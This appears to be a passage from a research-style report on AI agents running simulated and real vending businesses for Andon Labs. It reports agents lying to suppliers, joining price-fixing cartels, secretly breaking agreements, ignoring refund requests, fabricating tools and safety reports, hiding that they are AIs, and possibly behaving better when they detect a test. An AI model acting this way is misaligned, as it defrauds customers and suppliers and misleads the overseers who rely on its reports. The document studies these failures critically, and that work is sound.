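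Testing supervisors could be much cheaper because it wouldn't require running a shop. Researchers could take the roughly 900 requests that Seymour Cash decided and have people judge which ones a sensible manager would approve. They could then give the same requests to a copy of the shopkeeper's model, a different company's model and a simple program with fixed limits. They could also add forged documents and customers who keep arguing, since Seymour Cash gave a worse answer at the end of the newsroom exchange than at the start.

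## Whether cheating paid and whether reputation punished it

Nobody fined the agents in the Arena for lying, so any penalty had to come through trade. Customers could stop buying from a seller that ignored their complaints, suppliers could stop giving discounts to a buyer that lied, and rivals could stop believing a competitor that broke its word. If these losses were large enough, badly behaved agents should have earned less than honest ones.

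### Conduct and earnings

Andon Labs has run several pairs of models whose conduct clearly differed.

| Models | Setting | Better conduct | Higher earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Arena | GPT-5.5, though it joined cartels | GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Alone and in the Arena | Opus 4.8, though it joined cartels | Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | Arena | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
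| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Arena | Sol, which paid more refunds and broke fewer agreements | Sol, by about $400 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol | Alone | Astra, which never lied to suppliers | Astra, by about $1,100 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them, while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5 also quoted real prices to its suppliers, and Opus 4.7 made some up. But GPT-5.5 took part in the cartels, so its results are weak evidence that honest trading is profitable. Some of its profit may have come from overcharging the same customers whose refunds it paid.

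Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but still came last in its Arena round. When it ran the business alone, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort that Andon Labs tried.

The better-behaved model earned more in four of the five comparisons. If conduct and earnings were unrelated and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this favourable to good conduct would occur 19% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each appear in two of them.

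Some agents that cheated also did well. TechRadar reports that when Opus 4.6 came out, it earned far more than its rivals while avoiding refunds. It averaged $8,018, nearly 50% more than Gemini 3 Pro. It is unclear how honestly Gemini 3 Pro treated its own suppliers and customers, so these figures don't show that a dishonest model earned more than an honest one.

### An honest model that was easy to cheat

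Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than Opus 4.7 and did much worse financially. This is the best evidence that honesty costs money, although most of the mistakes that Andon Labs describes had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's overpriced "membership". It also often left its vending machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

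Opus 4.8 also accepted wholesale prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Honesty could explain some of the difference, because Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes and Opus 4.8 did not. It can't explain why Opus 4.8 paid a fraudulent wholesaler, since an honest trader can refuse to do that.

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's report on how it trained and tested the model, quotes the company's own explanation. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour, so it left that training out of Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest in the simulation, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

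Opus 4.8's honesty with suppliers may therefore come more from Anthropic's removal of some training than from any training aimed at this test. According to the review, the same removal may also have weakened the model in other areas. On one measure of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 0.26% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of the time against Opus 4.7.

Anthropic removed two kinds of training together and hasn't shown which one led to the lying. The newsletter article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* therefore goes a little too far in concluding that leaving out the business training made the model more trustworthy. It also asks which other kinds of knowledge make a model less honest, but learning to spot a fraudulent wholesaler doesn't obviously require learning to invent quotes. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve a model's business skills while keeping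 it ethical. GPT-6 Astra scored highly without lying to suppliers, which suggests that this is possible.

Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs ran it again with its effort set to "High" instead of "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max", it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled the context window faster, so the program had to condense the agent's history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the agent lost useful memories each time. If so, part of the gap between the two models comes from the effort setting rather than from honesty or business training.

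### The cost of paying refunds

Refunds allow a more direct calculation, at least for the July 2026 round. TechRepublic says Opus 5's total covers six games but doesn't say how many GPT-5.6 Sol's covers. It is probably the same six, since both models played in all of them. The balances in the table are TechFeed's rounded averages.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds over six games | $655 | $8.54 |
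| Refunds per game | $109.17 | $1.42 |
| Average final balance | About $7,400 | About $7,000 |
| Refunds as a share of the balance | 1.5% | 0.02% |

Refunds didn't decide the round. If Opus 5 had paid as much in refunds as Sol, it would have finished with about $6,890 instead of $7,000 and still come second, far ahead of Kimi K3. If Sol had paid almost nothing, it would have won by about $500 instead of $400. Even if the $655 in refunds came from a single game, it would be only 8.9% of Sol's balance.

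According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved "hundreds of dollars" on refunds. That is also a small part of its earnings, since $200 to $900 would be between 2% and 11% of its average final balance. By comparison, Opus 4.8's membership fee was nearly fourteen times what Sol paid in refunds over the whole round.

Refusing refunds appears to have raised profits, but only slightly. An agent could gain much more by avoiding one fraudulent wholesaler or getting a better price on drinks than by ignoring every customer who complained.

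### What comparing models can't settle

Two models differ in far more than honesty, so comparing their final balances doesn't show whether cheating was profitable. One model may be better at keeping its machine stocked, which can easily affect the balance more than lying does. A skilled liar may therefore beat an unskilled honest trader because of its skill. Likewise, Sol's win over Opus 5 doesn't show that better conduct was profitable, because Opus 5 behaved worse but may have lost because it set worse prices.

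The samples are also tiny. Even Andon Labs' five-run averages for solo scores can have margins of error above $1,000, so the $400 gap between Sol and Opus 5 in the Arena could disappear if they played another six games. Adding more models wouldn't help much unless the honest and dishonest ones were otherwise equally capable.

A better test would change only one email. Researchers could copy the simulation just before Opus 5.5 falsely told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda, and have the agent write truthfully that it pays $1.35 and wants to pay $1.00. They could send each version fifty times and compare the replies. If the honest request brought the price down to $1.10 on average, the lie would account for only 10 of the 35 cents the agent saved on each can. This test would take much less computation than simulating whole years, because it needs only one exchange with a supplier.

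A test like this would measure what a liar gains immediately, but not what they lose later if others find out and it damages their reputation.

### When keeping a promise pays

Economists have a standard way to work out when a seller should keep an agreement with its rivals. C is the seller's daily profit if everyone cooperates, D is its profit on a day when it alone defects, and P is its daily profit once the others are punishing it. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the seller gives to tomorrow's profit compared with today's. If δ is 0.9, a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today.

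If dealings continue indefinitely, the two choices are worth

keeping the agreement = C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

breaking it today = D + δP + δ²P + … = D + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

The top of the fraction is what the seller gains on the day it cheats. The bottom is the difference between what it earns on its best day and what it earns on each day of the punishment that follows. A larger gain from cheating makes the agreement harder to keep, and a harsher punishment makes it easier.

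Most of the numbers in this example come from Sol's price agreement in the Arena, where the cost was $1.50, the agreed minimum was $2.15 and Sol charged $2.14. Suppose customers buy 30 drinks a day from the three machines, always choosing the cheapest seller and splitting evenly when prices are equal.

C = 10 × $0.65 = $6.50

D = 30 × $0.64 = $19.20

If discovery leads to a price war in which nobody makes a profit, P is zero, and the threshold is (19.20 − 6.50) / 19.20, or about 0.66. The number of drinks cancels out, so the threshold would be the same on a busier street. Cheating would make sense only if a seller valued tomorrow's profit at less than two-thirds of today's, which would be extreme impatience for a business.

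Secrecy makes the agreement much harder to sustain. If the others take a week to notice, the cheat makes $19.20 on each of seven days before its profit disappears. Keeping the agreement is then worthwhile only if δ⁷ is at least 0.66, which requires a δ of about 0.94 a day.

TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Kimi K3 finished the round with less than half of what the others made, though nobody has shown how much of that gap was due to the breach. Kimi K3 could perhaps have guessed from its falling sales that the agreement had been broken. But sales in the simulation also vary with the weather and the season, so one bad day doesn't prove that a rival has cheated.

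The punishment in the Arena was also much weaker than a price war. Opus 5 matched Sol's price of $2.14. If all three sellers then stayed at that price, each would make $6.40 a day, only 10 cents less than under the original agreement.

| What happens after the undercut | Cheat's daily profit afterwards | Lowest δ at which keeping the agreement pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals notice after a day and start a price war | $0 | 0.66 |
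| Rivals notice after a week and start a price war | $0 | 0.94 |
| Rivals notice after a day and match the price | $6.40 | 0.99 |

Matching the price is a sensible way for a victim to win back customers, but it hardly hurts the cheat. In the example, the cheat gains $12.70 on the first day and then loses 10 cents a day, so it takes 127 days to lose what it gained. Sol's customers might prefer a real price war, which would punish Sol far more and give them cheaper drinks while it lasted.

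The example leaves out stock. Sol can sell 30 drinks in a day only if it has 30 in its machine. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece quotes, Sol had told the others that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. With just 20 drinks, an undercutter would make $12.80 on the first day, slightly less than the $13.00 it would make over two days at the agreed price, but it would get the money sooner and run no risk of being undercut first. A seller with a large stock has a much better reason to cheat.

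### A year with a known end

Andon Labs judges agents in the simulation by their bank balance after one year, so a dollar earned on day 300 counts as much as a dollar earned on day 1, and a dollar earned after the last day counts for nothing. An agent that acts on this rule has a discount factor (δ) of 1 until the end of the year and 0 afterwards.

Such an agent should be easy to deter for most of the year. If rivals notice a breach after one day, a two-day price war is enough, because the agent makes $19.20 over the three days by cheating and would have made $19.50 by keeping the agreement. If they notice only after a week, the price war has to last two weeks. The rivals also have to remember why they are fighting it, which they may not do if old emails have dropped out of their context windows.

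On the final day, sellers have no future cooperation to lose, so each does best by cheating. If they all expect this, nobody gains by being trustworthy the day before either, because the agreement will collapse whatever they do. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so in theory an agreement between perfectly rational sellers fails on day 1 if they know which day is the last.

Sellers can cooperate for a long time if they aren't sure the others will reason this way. A seller that thinks its partners will probably keep their word has a lot to lose by cheating when 200 days are left, but very little when two are left. Breaches should therefore become more common near the end of a run. Andon Labs could easily check this by listing the day of each of the 14 broken agreements from July 2026, or by hiding the end date from some of the agents. If breaches happened as often in the first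 month as near the end, the known final day would be a poor explanation for them.

### Reputation that works against customers

The same calculation applies when sellers agree to fix prices or to stop undercutting each other. A cartel lasts longer if its members can trust one another. A system that showed every seller which rivals had broken past agreements would therefore help a cartel and harm its customers.

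Threats and retaliation can hold a cartel together without any formal record, as with Opus 4.8's warning to Eastport and with the simple pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied. In both cases sellers had a reason to be reliable partners to each other, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

A cartel is also harder to sustain with more sellers. In the soda example, if rivals notice undercutting after a day and start a price war, the threshold for keeping the agreement is 0.49 with two sellers and 0.80 with five, because each member's share shrinks while the profit from undercutting everyone stays the same. This fits the result in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where language-model sellers came close to the competitive price only when there were five of them.

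The effect of reputation depends on who gets the information. Customers can avoid a bad seller if they can see how it handled earlier complaints. But sellers can also use records of how their rivals behaved in earlier cartels to choose better partners for the next one. Marketplace operators who wanted honest trade would publish the complaint records, and might do well to make it hard for sellers to collect the cartel records.

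During a game in the Arena, rivals can remember that Owen or Jordan cheated them, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they carry memories from one game to the next. Opus 5 could therefore break an agreement in one game and start the next with a clean record. Human traders can sometimes do this too by opening a business under a new name, but it usually costs them something.

### Customers and suppliers who don't compare notes

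The simulated customers probably don't punish bad treatment. The sales formula in the first Vending-Bench didn't include a seller's past conduct, and Andon Labs describes similar influences on sales in version 2. In the Arena, an agent that ignores many complaints would probably still get the sale if it charged a cent less than its neighbour.

If this is right, paying a refund costs the agent money and benefits only the customer. In that case, Opus 5 correctly reasoned that nothing would happen in the simulation if it ignored refund emails. Sol's payments can't have helped its reputation either, since there were no customers to impress.

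Sol paid about $108 more per game in refunds than Opus 5 did. At a profit of 64 cents a drink, that is the profit on about 168 drinks, or one every two days over the year. Real customers might remember an ignored complaint, and losing just one who bought a drink every other day would be enough to cancel what Opus 5 saved by ignoring complaints.

It is harder to judge whether suppliers could punish lying. A language model writes their emails, so a supplier could notice a contradiction if the model sees the earlier correspondence. But most of the lies in the published examples were about other companies, and the supplier could not check them. If a supplier discovered a lie after the buyer had left, as the one that rewarded Opus 4.6's false loyalty might have, it could only warn other suppliers. None of the published examples describes a supplier doing so.

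The simulation therefore can't show whether a bad reputation with customers or suppliers would restrain these agents. To find out, Andon Labs could make some customers return to machines whose agents treated them well, and let wholesalers see whether a buyer had kept its promises to others. It could tell the agents about this in half of the games. An agent that pays refunds only when it knows customers remember is protecting its profits, while one that pays them either way is more likely to behave well where nobody is keeping track.

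### Experiments with memory and public records

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play games simpler than a marketplace. Two players met for ten rounds and could see how the other had behaved in earlier rounds. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two sellers tempted to undercut each other face a similar choice. After a partner had defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner cooperated from then on.

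This is the harshest punishment possible, and by the formula above it should be the best at deterring a patient cheat. But agents that run shops often make mistakes, such as forgetting an agreed price, and an unforgiving agent could ruin a useful relationship over one lapse. GPT-4 became forgiving when it was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The Arena's newer models seem more forgiving, or at least more willing to deal again with somebody who has cheated them.

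In those games, each player remembered how its partner had treated it. With public reputations, players can also see how a partner treated others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested such reputations in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, who received twice the amount. The recipient couldn't return the favor directly, so giving made sense only if others would later reward it. Before deciding, a donor saw how the recipient had treated others in up to three earlier rounds. The more successful half of each 12-agent generation passed into the next, where new agents drew on the survivors' strategies.

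The models used this information very differently. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's, the Claude agents did even better, but the other two models didn't benefit. Results for the same model also varied between runs, apparently depending on how the first agents behaved. Marketplace operators couldn't assume that a reputation system would make every group of agents cooperate.

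All of these models are old by the Arena's standards, and the games gave them accurate records free. Sellers in a real market can buy reviews or invent awards, and some buying agents believe them. Even when a platform penalises false listings, as in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, any delay matters for the same reason as in Sol's cartel. Suppose a merchant makes three times its honest profit while a false listing is up, and nothing after the platform acts. The daily discount factor above which honesty pays is then 0.67 if the platform takes a day to act, and about 0.99 if it takes a month.

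## Whether the simulated conduct carries over to real shops

The lies and cartels in Vending-Bench may not predict how the same models would run a real shop, partly because an agent in the simulation risks only a lower score, while a shopkeeper who cheats people can lose customers or end up in court. Other reasons for doubt are the wording of the agents' instructions, signs that the models knew they were in a simulation, and the small number of runs. Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, but people there often step in before a mistake has consequences.

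### Instructions to win at any cost

The simulation's prompt tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. A model might reasonably take this as permission to bluff, as an honest person does at poker. If so, the lies are evidence of obedience more than dishonesty, and most of them should disappear under a milder prompt.

The obvious test is to run the same model again with a rule against telling suppliers anything false. Andon Labs hasn't published such a run, or a Vending-Bench 2 run with a milder goal. The closest example of a milder goal comes from Anthropic's office shop, where the agent's instruction was to generate profits. That agent apparently never lied to make money, but it was a much older model, so the instruction may not be the reason.

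The wording of the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers under the same instructions that Opus 4.7 had when it made some up. Real owners may not word their instructions much more carefully. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs told Luna, the agent in charge of its San Francisco shop, to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit.

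A shop owner could add a rule requiring honesty, but the agent might not follow it. On Andon Labs' real vending machines, agents gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. So even if the prompt caused the lies, it is worth running the simulation with an honesty rule to see whether the agent follows it.

### Models that know they are in a simulation

The researchers acknowledged to Inc. Russia that the models in the July 2026 round of the Arena knew they were in a simulation. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 had indicated the same thing months earlier, and points out that it had no real reputation or customer trust to protect. No real person is harmed when a simulated wholesaler loses 35 cents on a can of soda.

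Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people usually understand the difference between a game and real life, while nobody has shown that current models do. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the results entirely, but it doesn't show that the models confuse the two. A model that can tell them apart might behave much better in a real shop.

Agents could find it difficult to tell real shops from simulated ones. The agents on Andon Labs' real vending machines write emails on behalf of Vendings and Stuff, a company name also used in the simulation. An agent that recognised the name from training could easily treat a real supplier as fictional. Agents have also mistaken simulated events for real ones, and one drafted a report to the FBI about a simulated $2 fee.

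Anthropic's guidance for Claude says that exploiting a mistake in a training environment is generally acceptable, but that such environments can be hard to distinguish from real use. A Claude model might therefore see no harm in deceiving a supplier it believes is simulated, and it could apply the same reasoning to a real one.

Awareness of the simulation could also make the agents look better than they are, since a model may act more honestly when it detects signs of an honesty test. Andon Labs could look for either effect in its logs by comparing runs where the agent mentioned the simulation with runs where it didn't. The comparison would be inconclusive, because a model may detect the simulation without mentioning it.

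In its post on Fable 5, Andon Labs theorises that models learn bad behaviour when training rewards it, and then find ways to justify it so as not to think of themselves as bad. If that is right, the habit could appear wherever a situation resembles the training, whether or not the money is real. The best support for the claim about training is Anthropic's finding that business training contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty. The claim about justification relies on reading the models' reasoning, which may not show what drives their behaviour.

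### Few runs and selected transcripts

A handful of runs is enough to show that a model can lie to a supplier, but a clean record over the same number of runs means much less. Suppose a model lies to a supplier in a share q of its simulated years. The chance that six independent years contain no lie is

(1 − q)⁶

which is still 5% when q is 0.39. GPT-6 Astra never lied in its runs, but if it had six of them, this would be compatible with a model that lies in more than a third of years.

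Andon Labs also chooses which emails to publish, and it has a reason to pick the most striking. The lies are still real, and in September 2026 Andon Labs found lies by all three new models it tested. An outside researcher with the complete logs could count the true and false statements in them, which would be much more useful than more quotations.

### Anthropic's audit of Opus 5

In its own audit, Anthropic reported a low rate of deception for Opus 5, the model that broke eleven agreements in six Arena games. Both results can be accurate because the tests differ. In audits of this kind, Anthropic typically has one model put the tested model through many different situations and another score the transcripts. The resulting rate is an average over situations in which lying often has no benefit. Andon Labs puts a model in one situation for a simulated year, with a strong incentive to cheat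 throughout, and reports the incidents.

Even a low rate of deception can produce several deceptions in a simulated year, which contains 3,000 to 6,000 messages. At a hypothetical rate of one deceptive message per thousand, an agent would deceive somebody about three to six times a year, or 18 to 36 times over six games. A model probably lies more often when it has something to gain, and an average over many situations would not show this.

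The tests may also count different kinds of conduct. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied directly to customers in the simulation, but deliberately ignored emails from people who should have received refunds. An auditor looking for false statements would miss those unanswered emails. Breaking a price agreement is deceptive only if the agent already meant to break it when it agreed, so an auditor might classify it as something else.

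The audit is probably the better guide for somebody chatting with Opus 5, but the Arena is more relevant to an owner who plans to leave the model unsupervised for months with a bank account and a profit target.

### Seven office vending machines

Evidence from real businesses avoids some of these problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents running on six language models had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 worth of goods, or about $2,000 per machine. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs.

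To catch deception, power-seeking and other misbehaviour, Andon Labs' staff read almost all the conversations with customers. Other language models monitored the agents' messages as they worked, and a reasoning model later searched longer stretches of the logs. Andon Labs also read the agents' supposedly private notes.

Andon Labs found that all of its agents were very eager to please, in one case absurdly so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a Happy Hour with everything at $1, and a customer asked whether he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent misunderstood and offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When he told it to do the maths correctly, it agreed to give him $50,000 instead, then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. He got about $49,000 of credit for nothing.

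Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against revenue of $40. Andon Labs calls Ben's credit a direct loss of $49,000, but a shop with about $1,000 in its account could not have honoured it. Ben took advantage of the agent, though a customer who tried this in an ordinary shop would have been unlikely to collect.

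The agents also deceived people, in a rather different way from the simulated ones. When an Andon Labs employee asked a GPT-5 agent how it used Amazon, it described a tool that filled a shopping cart and waited for a human to confirm the order, but no such tool existed. After the employee challenged it, the agent made up the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Faced with a possible shutdown, it promised to stop using the tool but never admitted inventing it.

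Another agent, running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team and named its four members. When asked for the latest safety inspection report, an agent on the same model reasoned that it had no such document but wrote a summary anyway, saying the inspection had found no fire hazards. It also made up a link and claimed to have emailed the full report.

In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, the agent fabricated something to satisfy the person asking. A false safety report could get somebody hurt, but the agents gained no money from any of the deception. Andon Labs' report contains no example of an agent inventing a quote to get a lower price or cheating a customer for profit.

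This is only modest evidence that real agents don't do such things. The monitoring models were shown short stretches of messages and often couldn't check whether a claim was true, so they could easily have missed an invented quote. Andon Labs also helped with ordering when an agent asked, which may have left fewer chances to haggle. The models dated from mid-2025 and were older than any of those that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2.

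The agents tried to expand their businesses but didn't resist being shut down or try to collect sensitive information about customers. One agent created a board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman, which is closer to giving power away than to seeking it.

### Luna and Andon Market

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock, set prices and hired the staff. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that a visitor found candles of every kind, no price tags, and prices that seemed high even for San Francisco.

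Luna didn't always tell the applicants it interviewed that it was an AI. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, one applicant apologetically mentioned that he couldn't see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Good Morning America quotes Andon Labs' website as saying that Luna disclosed this "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". Saporiti writes in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence, opens* that Luna admitted it only when cornered and did the same with suppliers.

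This is the closest thing to exploitation in the reports about the shop. Many people would want to know before an interview that their boss would be a program, and Luna may have kept some applicants it would otherwise have lost. The founders say they only observed the hiring, so the choice seems to have been Luna's own. The conduct is still milder than inventing a price, because Luna told the truth when asked.

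Luna also told NBC in a phone interview why it had chosen a particular brand of tea for the shop, although the shop doesn't sell tea and Luna had nothing to gain by lying about it. Moneywise reports that Luna emailed within minutes to admit the mistake and said that it struggled with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". This resembles the invented shopping tool, except that Luna corrected itself.

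One employee seems to have taken advantage of Luna. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna did little about this for months because it had lost track of its employee handbook. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the employee also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" leaving the shop unattended.

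The snacks are a small but fairly clear case of someone ignoring an agent that couldn't enforce its decision. The lateness is harder to classify, because a competent manager would have acted much sooner, but the employee didn't have to deceive or pressure Luna to get away with it. These details come from Andon Labs, and the employee might tell the story differently.

Luna dismissed the employee only after Andon Labs reminded it of the handbook. Pirate Wires quotes the company as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us". To fill the vacancy, Luna quickly recommended someone who had missed the first interview appointment.

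Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the shop's balance had fallen to $61,200 by August and that Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management. Lenient management can't be the main reason. Even if each of the 17 late arrivals had cost the shop $500, Luna's estimate of the daily income needed to break even, the total would be $8,500 out of a loss of $38,800. The rent is $7,500 a month, so if it comes out of the same budget, four months' rent would account for $30,000. A human manager with the same lease might well have lost money too.

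SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) makes a more serious charge in its headline, that Luna paid women less. Doing so for the same work would be unfair and probably illegal, even if Luna didn't lie to anyone. But Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, too few to tell whether the gap came from bias against women or from differences in experience or duties.

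### Mona and the Stockholm café

Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs since mid-April 2026, with human baristas making the coffee. By early May the café had taken in about $5,700 and spent over $16,000. Less than $5,000 of its original budget was left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. A new café has to buy equipment and supplies before it can sell anything, so the first few weeks are weak evidence of whether the business could work.

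Mona's orders were often bad. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". No supplier seems to have tricked Mona into these orders.

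The café was open about being run by an AI. Business Today (2026) describes a greeting that tells customers they are in the first café run by an AI, and a wall-mounted phone they can use to call Mona. None of these accounts describes Mona deceiving a customer.

Mona treated its staff less well. A barista told AFP, as reported in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, that his salary was good but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases with his own money. An employee may find it hard to refuse his boss, so these requests could become exploitation if he was repaid late or not at all. The barista doesn't say whether that happened. Mona probably didn't plan to borrow from its staff, and may have asked only because it had no easy way to pay a shop itself, but the barista would still have been out of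 pocket for a while.

### Mistakes that people prevented

People employed by Andon Labs limited the damage in all these businesses, as the table shows.

| Business | What the agent did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office vending machine | Agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each | Kept the final say over purchases | No order |
| Office vending machine | Wrote to MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million | Rejected the email | MIT never received it |
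| Office vending machine | Took Happy Hour orders it couldn't afford | Questioned whether it could pay for them | The agent cancelled orders |
| Andon Market | Decided to dismiss an employee | Reviewed the decision and carried it out | The employee lost the job |
| Stockholm café | Set the barista's salary | Would have intervened if it had been too low | The salary stood |

The MacBook buyers had copied the name of an Andon Labs employee on Slack. The agent saw only users' names, so it couldn't tell them apart from the real employee. Like the journalists who used forged board minutes, they got what they wanted by falsely claiming someone else's authority. Without the final check on purchases, the machine could have lost far more than it usually took in.

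Andon Market has similar protections. Moneywise reports that staff still approve significant purchases, and Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name on the shop's website, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It asks what it calls the Board for help with broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic questions. Even if this is accurate, people could easily be making the decisions that matter most.

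These protections make it hard to tell from the field results whether the simulated conduct carries over. They reduce the losses from gullibility, so an unsupervised agent might do much worse with the same customers. They may also stop an agent from mistreating people, and Andon Labs said it would have stepped in over the barista's pay. But a person approving an agent's purchases might see only a good price and miss that the agent lied to get it.

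The real businesses offered no test for cartels like the Arena's, because no rival agents were selling the same goods to the same customers. The owners also didn't depend on sales to survive, and many visitors came out of curiosity about the AI. An agent running a shop with less money might be under more pressure to make money. Barmann quotes Petersson as saying that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", so a newer model in Luna's place might also be less forgiving to staff and suppliers.

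Andon Labs would not need to give Luna more freedom to find out whether the lying carries over. It has Luna's emails to suppliers and the quotes Luna received, so it could check every claim about a competing price with the same test it used on Opus 5.5. If Luna negotiated often and the quotes it cited were real, that would be good evidence that at least one Claude agent bargains honestly when the money is real.
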